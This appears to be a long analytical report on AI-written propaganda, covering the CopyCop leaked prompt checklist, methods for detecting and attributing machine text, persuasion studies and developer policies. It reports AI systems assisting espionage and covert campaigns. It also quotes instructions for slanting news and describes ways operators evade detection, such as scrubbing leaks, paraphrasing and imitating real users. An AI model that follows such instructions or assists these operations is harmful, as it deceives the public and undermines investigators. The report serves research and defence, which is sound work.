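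1. Extract the article from the source.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different, but keep its essence and characters.
4. Don't mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn President Zelensky of Ukraine.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them.
9. Talk about Putin positively.
10. Don't write about people the source doesn't mention.

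OpenAI gets this kind of information from its own records, but here any visitor to the website could read it. Although a partisan French blogger might also want to condemn Macron and praise Putin, a site that presents itself as ordinary news has no honest reason to insert an attack on the Ukrainian army into a story about Epstein.

The article is in French but the checklist is in English, so the operators may have written their prompts in English too. If they did, a developer with access to the prompts would not have seen any Russian in them. The leak shows what the operators wanted, but the attribution to a pro-Russian operation is based on earlier work by VIGINUM and Insikt Group.

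The checklist does not describe the article accurately. It marks the condemnation of Macron as done, but the article, which Icard and colleagues print in full in translation, never mentions him. The article mildly criticizes Zelensky and praises Putin for his "clear-sighted and objective vision".

Some of the instructions do seem to have affected the whole collection. About 11% of the sentences in an average CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in 2,385 French newspaper articles on similar subjects. This difference is consistent with the instruction not to mention other media. But people writing propaganda without AI might also quote less, because they may have no sources, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of propaganda.

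The great advantage of prompt leaks for an investigator is that one can be enough. Suppose that only 2% of an operation's articles contain a leak, and that leaks occur independently. The chance that a website with 100 articles has at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

An operator who publishes many posts without reading them will probably let a revealing mistake through. Having more posts helps much less with detecting weak traces of a first language, because posts from the same model tend to mislead a classifier in the same way.

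Operators can easily prevent these leaks, though, by having a second model delete everything that isn't part of the article. Leaks are also easy to fake. Anyone could write pro-Putin instructions and paste them into an article to make a website look Russian, which would take less skill than imitating a Russian speaker's English. And a site without leaks may still be machine-written, so the other 34 websites can't be ruled out.

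Repeated sentences were another clue. After removing exact duplicates, Icard and colleagues found that nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. Repetition doesn't require AI, since newspapers reuse agency reports and people copy and paste. Shared sentences would be most useful for connecting websites that pretend to be independent, but the published figures don't separate repetition within a site from repetition between sites.

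### Which model rewrote the articles?

Insikt Group had concluded that the operators ran models from Meta's Llama 3 family on their own machines, and it listed three likely versions, two of them modified so that they no longer refuse requests. Icard and colleagues tested this conclusion with a method called RAIDAR, which measures how much a model changes a text when prompted to improve it. A model should change its own text less, because that text already has the wordings the model tends to use.

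The test went as follows:

1. A candidate model rewrote each CopyCop article seven times, following a different short instruction each time, such as "Polish this text in French".
2. A program counted the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the original into the rewrite. This count is called the Levenshtein distance.
3. The program converted the count into a similarity score between 0 and 1 and averaged the seven scores.
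4. The researchers repeated all of this with the newspaper articles and compared the averages.

For an original text $a$ and a rewrite $b$, the score is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}(a, b)}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

If a model changed "grey cat" to "gray cat", for example, the distance would be 1 and the longer text would have 8 characters, so the score would be 0.875. If a Llama 3 model had written the CopyCop articles, they should score higher than the newspaper articles when a Llama 3 model rewrites them. The researchers also tried four models that nobody suspected:

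| Rewriting model | Family | Suspected by Insikt Group | Changes to CopyCop articles, compared with newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 | Yes | Fewer |
| Dolphin | Llama 3 | Yes | Fewer |
| Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | Fewer |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | No | Fewer, with the largest gap |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral | No | Fewer |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma | No | More |

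The prediction held for all three Llama models, but the gap was largest for a model from Mistral, a French company. Icard and colleagues mention two possible explanations but have no evidence to decide between them. The operators may also have used Mistral models, or Llama and Mistral models may produce text too similar for the test to distinguish.

The result for Gemma is harder to explain because it changed the CopyCop articles more than the newspaper articles. If a model only tended to leave machine-written text alone, Gemma should have changed the CopyCop articles less, or about equally, so something besides authorship must affect the score. For example, the CopyCop articles contain fewer quotations, and models may treat quotations differently from other sentences. Such a difference could also have produced some of the gap for the Llama models.

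The effect was also small. An article's collection explained only about 2% of the variation in how much the models changed it. That was enough for a clear average difference across some 5,000 articles, but a single article's score would be nearly useless for identifying its collection.

Researchers could use the leaked checklist to run a fairer test. They could have each candidate model rewrite the same newspaper articles according to the checklist's ten instructions, then check which candidate's output the seven models treat most like the real CopyCop articles. All the texts would then have the same kind of source and the same slant. This test would take a lot of computing, since the original needed an average of 95.5 hours on a powerful graphics processor for each model. For now, the rewriting test gives modest support to Insikt Group's conclusion about Llama 3, and the case for Mistral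 is weaker.

### Asking a current model which lab wrote a text

Desai and colleagues, in a preprint of December 2026, tried something much simpler. They gave a model one text and asked which model had written it, with no list of candidates and no internet access. The test used 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces in English by 34 models from 11 labs. These are the shares for which each model named the right lab:

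| Model that guessed | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The models cited simple clues in their explanations. GPT models hedge their claims and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude models put spaces around dashes, and Gemini models mix curly and straight quotation marks. The ability to identify the lab behind a text carried over to other languages. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98.5% of French opinion pieces from the big three labs and 17% of those from other labs.

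The high figures can mislead an investigator, who doesn't know in advance whether a text comes from one of the big three. Fable 5.2's attributions to OpenAI were right only 39% of the time, and its attributions to Anthropic 51%. Most of the errors were on texts by other labs' models. It attributed nearly everything by Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude, and most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. Desai and colleagues suspect distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's output and picks up some of its style.

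This is a problem for investigators because they most need to identify a model when no developer has records of its use. The operators behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister that OpenAI learned about in early 2026 apparently ran mostly Chinese models on their own machines. If those models wrote like Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8 Max, an investigator who asked Fable 5.2 which model wrote the text would probably conclude that it was Claude or ChatGPT, and Anthropic or OpenAI would then search its records and find nothing.

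The experiment can't settle the CopyCop case either. It included no Llama models and only one Mistral model, Mistral Large 3. Fable 5.2 recognised it 92% of the time, but it is much larger and newer than Mistral 7B. The texts also came from straightforward requests, such as writing an opinion piece on a given topic. Nobody seems to have tested whether the style of a lab's models still shows when a user asks for a post that sounds like a nurse from Texas. Operators can also change dashes and quotation marks with search and replace. OpenAI has found that more and more operators use several models, so the text may mix the habits of two labs.

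A watermark would be more reliable where one exists. The developer slightly shifts the model's choice of words according to a secret key, and someone with the key can later test a text for the pattern. But Icard and colleagues consider watermarks unsuitable for uncooperative users, because the signal must be added while the model is writing. An operator with an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, and one who uses a company's watermarked model can have another model reword the text, which would probably weaken the pattern.

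### Honest people also write with AI

Detecting that a model wrote a text is easier than identifying which model did, and current models detect it very well. Desai and colleagues tested them on 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written, as did Pangram 4.1, a program trained to detect AI text. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The full collection includes 657 essays by learners of English, so non-native English apparently doesn't lead these detectors to misclassify human writing.

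GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon did less well when a model had reworded or polished a person's draft, which is what many influence operators ask for. They recognised between 81% and 83% of such texts as AI prose. Some of these edits were very light, and in one set they changed a median of 2% of the words. The documents averaged 751 words, so the results are a poor guide to ten-word comments like those the Philippine marketing company produced.

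Even a perfect detector of AI text would not find operators, because so many other people use the same tools. Pangram labelled 28 of 1,258 long, recent Reddit comments as AI-written, about 2%. The researchers had left out accounts that looked like bots. Pangram also labelled 770 of 1,559 published peer reviews of scientific papers as AI-written, or 49%. Desai and colleagues also cite an estimate that 31% of the text on a filtered set of web pages from August 2026 was AI-generated.

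Take the invented platform from earlier, with 1,000,000 accounts, of which operators run 1,000. Suppose that every operator writes with AI and that a detector never makes a mistake:

| Honest users who write with AI | Honest users flagged | Operators flagged | Flagged accounts run by operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,980 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 30% | 299,700 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model wrote every flagged post, but the flags are weak evidence of foreign influence, since most of the people flagged only wanted help with their writing.

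The older methods treated some of those people unfairly. If a Russian immigrant now uses a chatbot to add missing articles like "the", a detector will flag her for using AI instead. People who write in a second language have an especially good reason to use these tools, so treating AI prose as suspicious could bring back much of the old bias against them.

Knowing which lab's model someone used reveals little about who they are. A post by Claude or ChatGPT could come from almost anyone. A post by a Chinese model is not much more telling, because the best Chinese models are free to download and people use them all over the world. In the CopyCop case, the strong evidence of deception was the fake newspapers and the instructions to slant the news. A small honest news site might also publish articles that a Llama model had rewritten, and might even leave in a stray note to the editor.

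### Naming the person who wrote a text

Current models can sometimes go further and name a human author. Desai and colleagues gave models one text at a time, again with no candidate list, writing samples or internet access. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews of machine learning papers from 2020. It also gave the right username for 31% of the Reddit comments tested, all of which had at least 200 words and were newer than its training data.

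Success depended heavily on how much the person had posted in the same Reddit forum over the course of a year:

| Earlier posts and comments | Fable 5.2 correct | Opus 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 33% | 18% |
| 201 to 500 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 69% | 36% |

Without a search engine, a model can name a writer only if it learned the name in training, along with what that person tends to write about and how. Desai and colleagues checked this by showing Opus 5.5 only the usernames and asking how familiar it was with each. It later identified 44% of the comments by users it had rated as familiar and 4% of the others. Longer reasoning helped only a little with unfamiliar users. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 named about 8% of the users it had rated unfamiliar, compared with none at lower settings.

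Both style and content helped to identify people. Reviewers often cited their own papers, and writers returned to favourite subjects. In one case Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer of a paper on wellbeing partly from a description of their own research and partly from British spelling with "faintly non-native syntax". Traces of a first language can therefore help to identify an individual, if the model already has information about someone who fits.

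### Author naming after a paraphrase

To test whether rewriting protects an author, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase the texts, with instructions to make the style less identifiable and keep the meaning. They made two versions of each text. These are the results when Opus 5.5 tried to name the authors:

| Texts | Original | Paraphrased (average of two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
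| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Published peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Among the writers Opus had recognised, paraphrasing hid most of those who wrote private reviews, but well under half of those who posted on Reddit and very few of those who wrote research papers. A paraphrase keeps the subject, and in some fields the subject nearly identifies the author. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus could name an author for 53% of them from the title and abstract alone. The private reviews came from only six people, so paraphrasing might hide a different share of another group.

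Reviews that people published with AI's help give a more realistic picture. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the published reviews that Pangram labelled human, 24% of those labelled mixed, and 3.5% of those labelled AI. Some of this difference may arise because well-known scientists might write more of their reviews themselves. But the difference suggests that a text written mostly by a model reveals much less about its user than a paraphrase of the user's own draft.

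Identifying an author is much easier with a list of possible authors. The classifier that Khan and colleagues used only had to choose among nine reviewers. Even after a small Llama model had done an ordinary paraphrase of the text, the classifier had an F1 score of 29 out of 100, while random guessing would score around 11. Fable 5.2 named 76% of a sample of the confidential reviewers when given a list of 3,672 possible names, compared with 55% without the list.

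An investigator with a leaked staff list, like the documents insiders took from the Internet Research Agency, could try the same thing. But the employees' known writing would probably be in Russian and the posts in English. Neither study tested whether a model or classifier can recognise a writer across two languages, and translating with a model would remove many of the writing habits that might identify them.

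### What this means for new fake accounts

A newly created account is about the worst case for a model asked to name an author from a text. The username can't be in the model's training data, and knowing it wouldn't help, because the investigator wants to know who runs the account. That person is probably an employee who has published little in English under their own name. If the posts are also machine-written, a current model will almost certainly fail to name that person.

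Fable 5.2 also failed to name most ordinary Reddit users who posted only occasionally, so its failure to name an author isn't suspicious in itself. The author could be an operator in St. Petersburg or an American who joined the platform this week to complain about her electricity bill, and the experiments offer no way to tell the two apart.

If an invented journalist publishes under the same name for years, later models may learn the journalist's style and could then recognise it in an article published under a new name. A model might also detect that an operator has taken over an account with a long history, if it has learned the original owner's style and the posts suddenly stop matching it. But the owner's style could also change because they started using a chatbot. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on a real operation.

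Text that a model attributes to a particular person may also be an imitation. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. Opus had rated 166 of these users as familiar and recognised their real comments. When it then judged its own imitations of those 166, it named the intended user for at least one of the two comments in 45% of cases. An operator could use this to make text look like a real person's work without collecting any of that person's writing.

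Comparing new accounts with each other may be more promising than trying to identify their authors. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small models that can run on ordinary computers, having them write as invented people with set backgrounds and political views. The characters' style of expression stayed very consistent across contexts. This consistency would help an operator maintain a persona, but the paper notes that it may also make the accounts easier to detect.

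An investigator could look for groups of supposedly unrelated accounts that write too much alike. But millions of people use the same few models, so two strangers who have ChatGPT polish their posts will also sound alike. The investigator would also need to find something that strangers are unlikely to share, such as whole sentences, the same leaked instruction, or a habit of posting the same story within minutes of each other.

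## Whether native-sounding text makes an operation more effective

Ordinary readers may notice that an account claiming to be from Ohio keeps leaving out "the", even though they don't compare hundreds of accounts for shared sentences. A language model that restores the missing words removes a warning for readers as well as a clue for investigators. How much this helps the operator depends on how strongly readers reacted to the mistakes and whether bad English was limiting the operation's effectiveness.

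### Experiments that changed only the errors

In *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020) had 301 people in Britain rate the trustworthiness of short texts about multiple sclerosis, written like posts on a health forum, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each text came in four versions: without errors, with five misspellings, with five words in needless capitals, or with both. No participant saw two versions of the same text or knew that the study was about errors. Misspellings lowered trustworthiness by 8.9 points, capitals by 6.4, and the two together by 14.3, close to the sum of the separate effects.

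*Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller experiment, with 100 participants, that varied the number of misspellings. Two misspellings lowered a text's trust rating by 5.9 points, and five lowered it by 13.5. The five-error drop was nearly half the 28.6-point difference that content made between the most and least trusted of the nine texts.

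These two experiments isolate the effect of surface errors, because nothing else in the texts changed. But the errors were slips such as "pisitive" and "theere", which native speakers also make when they type in a hurry. Readers may have thought the writer was careless or badly educated, and neither experiment measured whether they thought the writer was foreign. An operator could also have removed these mistakes with a spell checker long before ChatGPT.

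The size of the penalty probably depends on the setting too. The participants were judging medical claims that few of them could check, so they had little besides the writing to judge by. Someone reading a political post usually has an opinion already. Witchel and colleagues also cite a study of recruiters in which ten misspellings in a job application did no more harm than five, and recruiters who spelled badly were more forgiving.

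A reader who sees "pisitive" in a covert account's post may take the author less seriously but still believe that he is a retired American soldier. To measure how much warning readers lose when a language model removes an operator's mistakes, researchers would need to show readers the same political posts with and without typical Russian mistakes, then ask where the author comes from as well as whether they trust him. None of the studies in this section did that.

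### Persona distortions from AI help

The best evidence on how AI assistance changes a writer's apparent background comes from *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Across three studies, 2,939 people in Britain wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions. In the main study, 1,501 of them each wrote about three proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version of each paragraph, working from the writer's own paragraph, from bullet points, or just from a number showing how strongly the writer agreed with the proposal.

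Writers could edit the model's version of their paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the model's versions, mostly very slightly. They preferred the model's version to their own 63% of the time. Another 10,017 people, who were told nothing about AI, then rated the paragraphs and their writers. Röttger and colleagues call the difference between the ratings of a writer's own version and the model's version a distortion.

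With AI help, the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. If readers would otherwise take 80% of writers for native speakers (odds of 4 to 1), AI help would raise that to about 94%. Writers also seemed more educated (5.3 times the odds of a higher rating) and richer (4.4 times).

The writers matched the British population in age, gender and race, so most were presumably native speakers. Much of the effect may therefore come from readers who mistook a native speaker's clumsy writing for a foreigner's. If so, the warning sign that readers lose was never very reliable, and it would have flagged many innocent people, as the troll classifiers did.

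Röttger and colleagues then tested whether the different impressions affected what readers did. In one experiment, 802 readers each received 20p per round and decided how much to entrust to a paragraph's author. In another, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. These are the advantages of AI-assisted paragraphs over the writers' own:

| How much the AI version had changed readers' impressions | Extra money entrusted, out of 20p | Extra change of opinion, on a 100-point scale |
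|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.58p | No significant difference |
| A lot | 2.49p | 2.87 points |
| Both groups together | 1.56p | 1.41 points |

These gains can't be attributed to fluency, because readers may simply have found the better-argued paragraphs more convincing. Both experiments used only paragraphs that a model had written from bullet points, so the model supplied arguments and details as well as good English. In the main study, AI help raised ratings of informativeness by 23.4 points out of 100, but ratings of clarity by only 9.5. The measure of changed impressions averaged 20 ratings, such as clarity and confidence, but didn't include whether the writer seemed to be a native speaker.

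An operator who has a model polish a finished draft will probably gain less. The average distortion on those 20 ratings was 10.2 points when the model worked from bullet points, 6.0 when it was told to "improve" a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" one. But weak writing changed the most. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. So operators with poor English may benefit more than the average British volunteer.

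Some of the changes would hinder an operator. The models made writers seem friendlier, more optimistic and less angry. That tone suits an operator posing as a think tank better than one posing as a laid-off factory worker furious about immigration, who also shouldn't sound like a well-paid graduate. An operator can ask for an angrier and less educated voice, but the study did not include such instructions, so we can't tell from it how convincing the result would be.

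### Model-written propaganda in 2021 and 2023

The first large comparison of AI-generated text with real propaganda predates ChatGPT. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write three articles on each of the same topics. They gave the model a sentence or two containing the original's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. Respondents said whether they agreed with that point, for instance that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians.

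| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each topic, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, which Goldstein and colleagues thought might come from non-native writers. The articles still persuaded people in a survey, nearly doubling agreement and doing slightly better than GPT-3's unselected output. The errors may have made them less persuasive than they would otherwise have been, but nobody tested corrected copies.

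The edited prompt comes closest to testing the effect of better English. Goldstein and colleagues imitated a fluent English speaker by correcting the example articles, and agreement rose from 43.5% to 46.4%. But they also replaced the excerpt from the original with their own plain statement of its main point, the same statement that respondents later judged. Articles written from that statement would probably persuade more people to agree with it even if their English were no better. The 52.7% figure is also too generous because it uses the articles that scored best in the survey, and an operator choosing among three drafts would not have those scores.

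In a newsletter article that shares the study's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Stafford doubts that the survey measured the kind of persuasion people worry about. Respondents who had no view on Syrian oil may have agreed only because they had just read the claim. Real propaganda would have to change beliefs people already hold, for longer than a few minutes, or get them to do something that requires effort or sacrifice. This objection applies equally to human and model-written articles, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it makes both figures a poor guide to what happens outside a survey.

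In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet and credited its articles to invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites, mostly the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced those sites' names with its own. On 20 September its articles switched to original wording. One article that day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

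Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months earlier in the year. They chose those months for comparison because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and using that period would have made the increase look larger. They can't rule out that the operators also hired people or changed their plans at the same time.

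The site also began to draw on a wider range of sources, including Fox News and Russian state media whose articles the model translated. To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues had a program sort the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimate the share $p_i$ of each article that belonged to topic $i$. They then calculated each article's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article divides more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence that the website's coverage broadened than the new sources are, because the average describes the mix of topics within each article. A site that covered 28 topics but kept each article to one would score zero.

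For the survey, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. The operators therefore more than doubled their output without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

However, this result provides almost no evidence about the effect of native-sounding English, because DC Weekly's articles were fluent before it used AI. It had stolen them from professional outlets, one of them American. The model added wording that a search engine couldn't trace to another site, a slant chosen by the operators, and speed.

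Varied wording is useful to operators even if their English is already perfect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* starts from the finding that people tend to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting identical text from many accounts, which is easy to spot. A model can instead write a different version for every account.

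### Finding an audience

Many operations fail because few people read their posts, however well written they are. The operators behind the International Burke Institute had ChatGPT hide signs that they were Russian, but most of their posts still got few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of level three on the six-level Breakout Scale, meaning it had reached several platforms and showed some signs of reaching genuine audiences.

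OpenAI has an interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieved little, although in this case outsiders could see the low view counts. The operations it catches may also be less capable than those it misses. But other specialists have been similarly cautious. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) write that researchers had expected AI to make campaigns better and more sophisticated, and report that it has increased the speed and scale of production. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve quality as well as quantity, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

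Storm-1516, the Russian operation that used DC Weekly and later the CopyCop sites, has attracted far more attention. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) follows 11 false stories that the operation released between July 2023 and December 2024. All claimed that Ukraine's President Zelensky or his wife had bought luxuries, such as yachts, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. These stories are easy to track because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before.

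For each story, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the weeks that followed. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Share of posts or searches about the Zelenskys | Before release | Release week | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keywords | about 0% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Posts on X suggesting corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | no significant change | no significant change |
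| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

The second row matters most because it shows that the stories added to talk of corruption rather than just replacing other accusations. But the effect was brief, and over the full 78 weeks of the study, the 11 releases raised the share of posts suggesting corruption by about one percentage point. Fact-checkers responded quickly to nearly every story, but posts debunking such accusations made up only 0.3% of the total.

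In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill explained that Storm-1516 invents a story, puts it online, and uses social media influencers to get it into communities that want to believe it. Members then repeat it without knowing where it came from. The French agency VIGINUM examined 77 of Storm-1516's stories and found that paid influencers with large followings did most of the spreading. It saw no widespread use of bots. Since American influencers already write like Americans, and their followers may never read a sentence by a Russian operator, the operator's English matters much less than it did at the Internet Research Agency, whose employees had to pass as Americans themselves.

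Linvill argues that such a campaign can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs, because politicians respond to what their supporters seem to be talking about. US Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene shared the yacht story while opposing aid to Ukraine. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance repeated another of the operation's stories. But Greene may well have opposed the aid anyway, and Warren and colleagues did not measure effects on policy.

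Their study also doesn't prove that distribution matters more than language. It didn't compare these stories with any that Storm-1516 released without influencers or in worse English. The operators may have timed some releases for weeks when Zelensky was already in the news, and the researchers may have missed stories that failed completely. Comparing Storm-1516 with the Burke Institute suggests that an audience is harder to get than good English, but a story about a president's secret Bugatti would probably spread further than an index of national sovereignty no matter who posted it.

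Faster writing doesn't seem essential for the false stories. Storm-1516 released about one a week during the study, and a single employee could write that many without a model. Models were more useful for the thousands of ordinary articles that made a site like DC Weekly look like a newspaper. Releasing more false stories could still help, because interest in each one fades within a week or two. Meduza reports that Storm-1516 produced them twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before.

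Good English can also help operators reach more readers. The Iranian operators behind "Bogus Bylines" had to get past editors, and Mina notes that their articles reached established outlets such as Middle East Monitor. When an editor would reject a clumsy draft, fluent writing can get operators an audience that a new social media account could take years to build. It is unknown how many of those articles would have been rejected without ChatGPT. Researchers could estimate this by asking editors to judge the operators' drafts and the revised versions without knowing which was which, but no one seems to have tried.

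## Whether developers should treat requests to sound native as a misuse risk

The Iranian operators who posed as American journalists had ChatGPT revise their English drafts. A Persian-speaking student in Ohio might ask it for the same help with an essay. A developer could refuse such requests, grant them, or grant them and review the account. Choosing one policy for all of them is hard because people who want to sound native ask for very different things.

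### Six kinds of request

| What the user asks for | A harmless use | A harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | A student's scholarship application | Status reports on covert campaigns, from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement |
| Translation | A clinic's leaflet for patients | Posts for the Russian network Rybar, some of which appeared on accounts with no declared link to it |
| Adapting a text for a region | A manual from Spain, reworded for Mexican customers | Articles in Latin American Spanish for a Russian state outlet and a supposedly independent Telegram channel |
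| Imitating a dialect or group | Dialogue in a novel | Messages in Syrian Arabic to recruit informants |
| Writing in the first person as a member of a group | A monologue for a play | UN testimony for supposedly independent witnesses to the war in Sudan |
| Producing many such personas for posting | Invented customers for testing a shop's own review page | Batches of 50 tweets meant to look like grassroots opinion in Kenya |

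The first two harmful uses come from OpenAI's February 2026 report and the other four from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

When a user asks for proofreading, the model may be able to infer the writer's first language from the mistakes in the draft, but an honest letter and a deceptive one can contain the same mistakes. A user who asks for a dialect or a first-person voice wants to sound like someone else, but novelists often want that too. Only a request for many personas comes close to revealing deception, and even then it depends on what the user says about posting. The Kenyan operator made the deception clear by telling Claude that the tweets should look like spontaneous comments and not like a campaign.

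Developers can tell little about how much harm a request can do from how openly deceptive it is. Anthropic found no sign that the Kenyan tweets had influenced any real people. The Syrian messages were part of an attempt to pay people for information about Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. The operator worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the wording. This was espionage rather than an influence operation, but it is the clearest published case of a model's command of a dialect letting someone do what they could not have done alone.

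Many operators have no non-native phrasing to hide. In at least three of the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes, the operators were probably writing in their own language: the Kenyan, a Bangladeshi who mass-produced fake news in Bengali, and members of an Iranian opposition group who wrote mostly in Persian.

### What the companies prohibit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish rules for users, and none bans translation, dialect or native-sounding text as such. The rules mostly concern deception, though they differ in what they prohibit.

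Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits creating fake personas or accounts to "mislead people about their origin or attribution". It also prohibits hiding who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion, or spreading such content through outlets that only appear independent. Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction are exempt. A novelist may therefore have Claude write as a nurse from Texas, but a Russian operator may not post that text as a real nurse's opinion. The sponsorship rule would also cover an operation that has flawless English because it employs Americans.

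Read literally, the rule on personas would apply to an Iranian dissident who claims to live in another city so the police can't find her. The policy has no exception for people who disguise their origin for their own safety, although Anthropic may well choose not to enforce it against them.

In June 2024, Anthropic prohibited users from promoting any candidate, party or political position, even openly. Its current policy has no such ban.

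OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit deceit, impersonation, election interference and political campaigning. Under the company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, users may have ChatGPT help draft or edit a speech, but may not use it to create campaign messages at scale, fake comments or fake letters from voters.

OpenAI's rule can therefore apply even when nobody is deceived. Suppose a candidate for a Texas city council wants to email Vietnamese-speaking voters in their own language, under her own name. If she has ChatGPT translate the email, she seems to break the rule, which covers adapting mass messages as well as writing them. She would apparently be allowed to use Claude for the same translation.

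Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating "an individual (living or dead)". This clause arguably doesn't cover most covert accounts, because they pose as invented people. Google also prohibits "other deceptive actions" and passing off generated content as entirely human work to deceive. Those clauses are broad enough to cover an influence operation, though the policy never mentions one.

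### Labels under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed labelling duties on developers and publishers. According to the European Commission, developers must add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate, including text. SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) adds that AI-generated or AI-altered text on matters of public interest needs a clear label. The code of practice, published in June, is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties.

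Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content* describes an important exception. Text on matters of public interest needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. An immigrant who has a chatbot polish her article about pensions, checks it and publishes it under her own name would probably qualify. A newspaper that unknowingly printed an Iranian operator's column after an editor had read it would presumably qualify too.

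A covert operator is unlikely to add a label voluntarily. Even if one did, readers would learn that a model had written the text, but not that someone in Moscow had ordered it. Machine-readable marks don't depend on the operator's honesty, but they don't show who ordered the text either, and operators who run open-weight models can leave them out. None of these duties seems to require a developer to refuse a request for native-sounding text or to ask where the user comes from.

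### What happened after models refused

The best-documented refusal concerns the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. In mid-October 2025, shortly before she became prime minister, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit her. The plan included sending complaints about her views on immigration from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents of Japan. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month it polished the same user's status report on a campaign with mostly the same themes.

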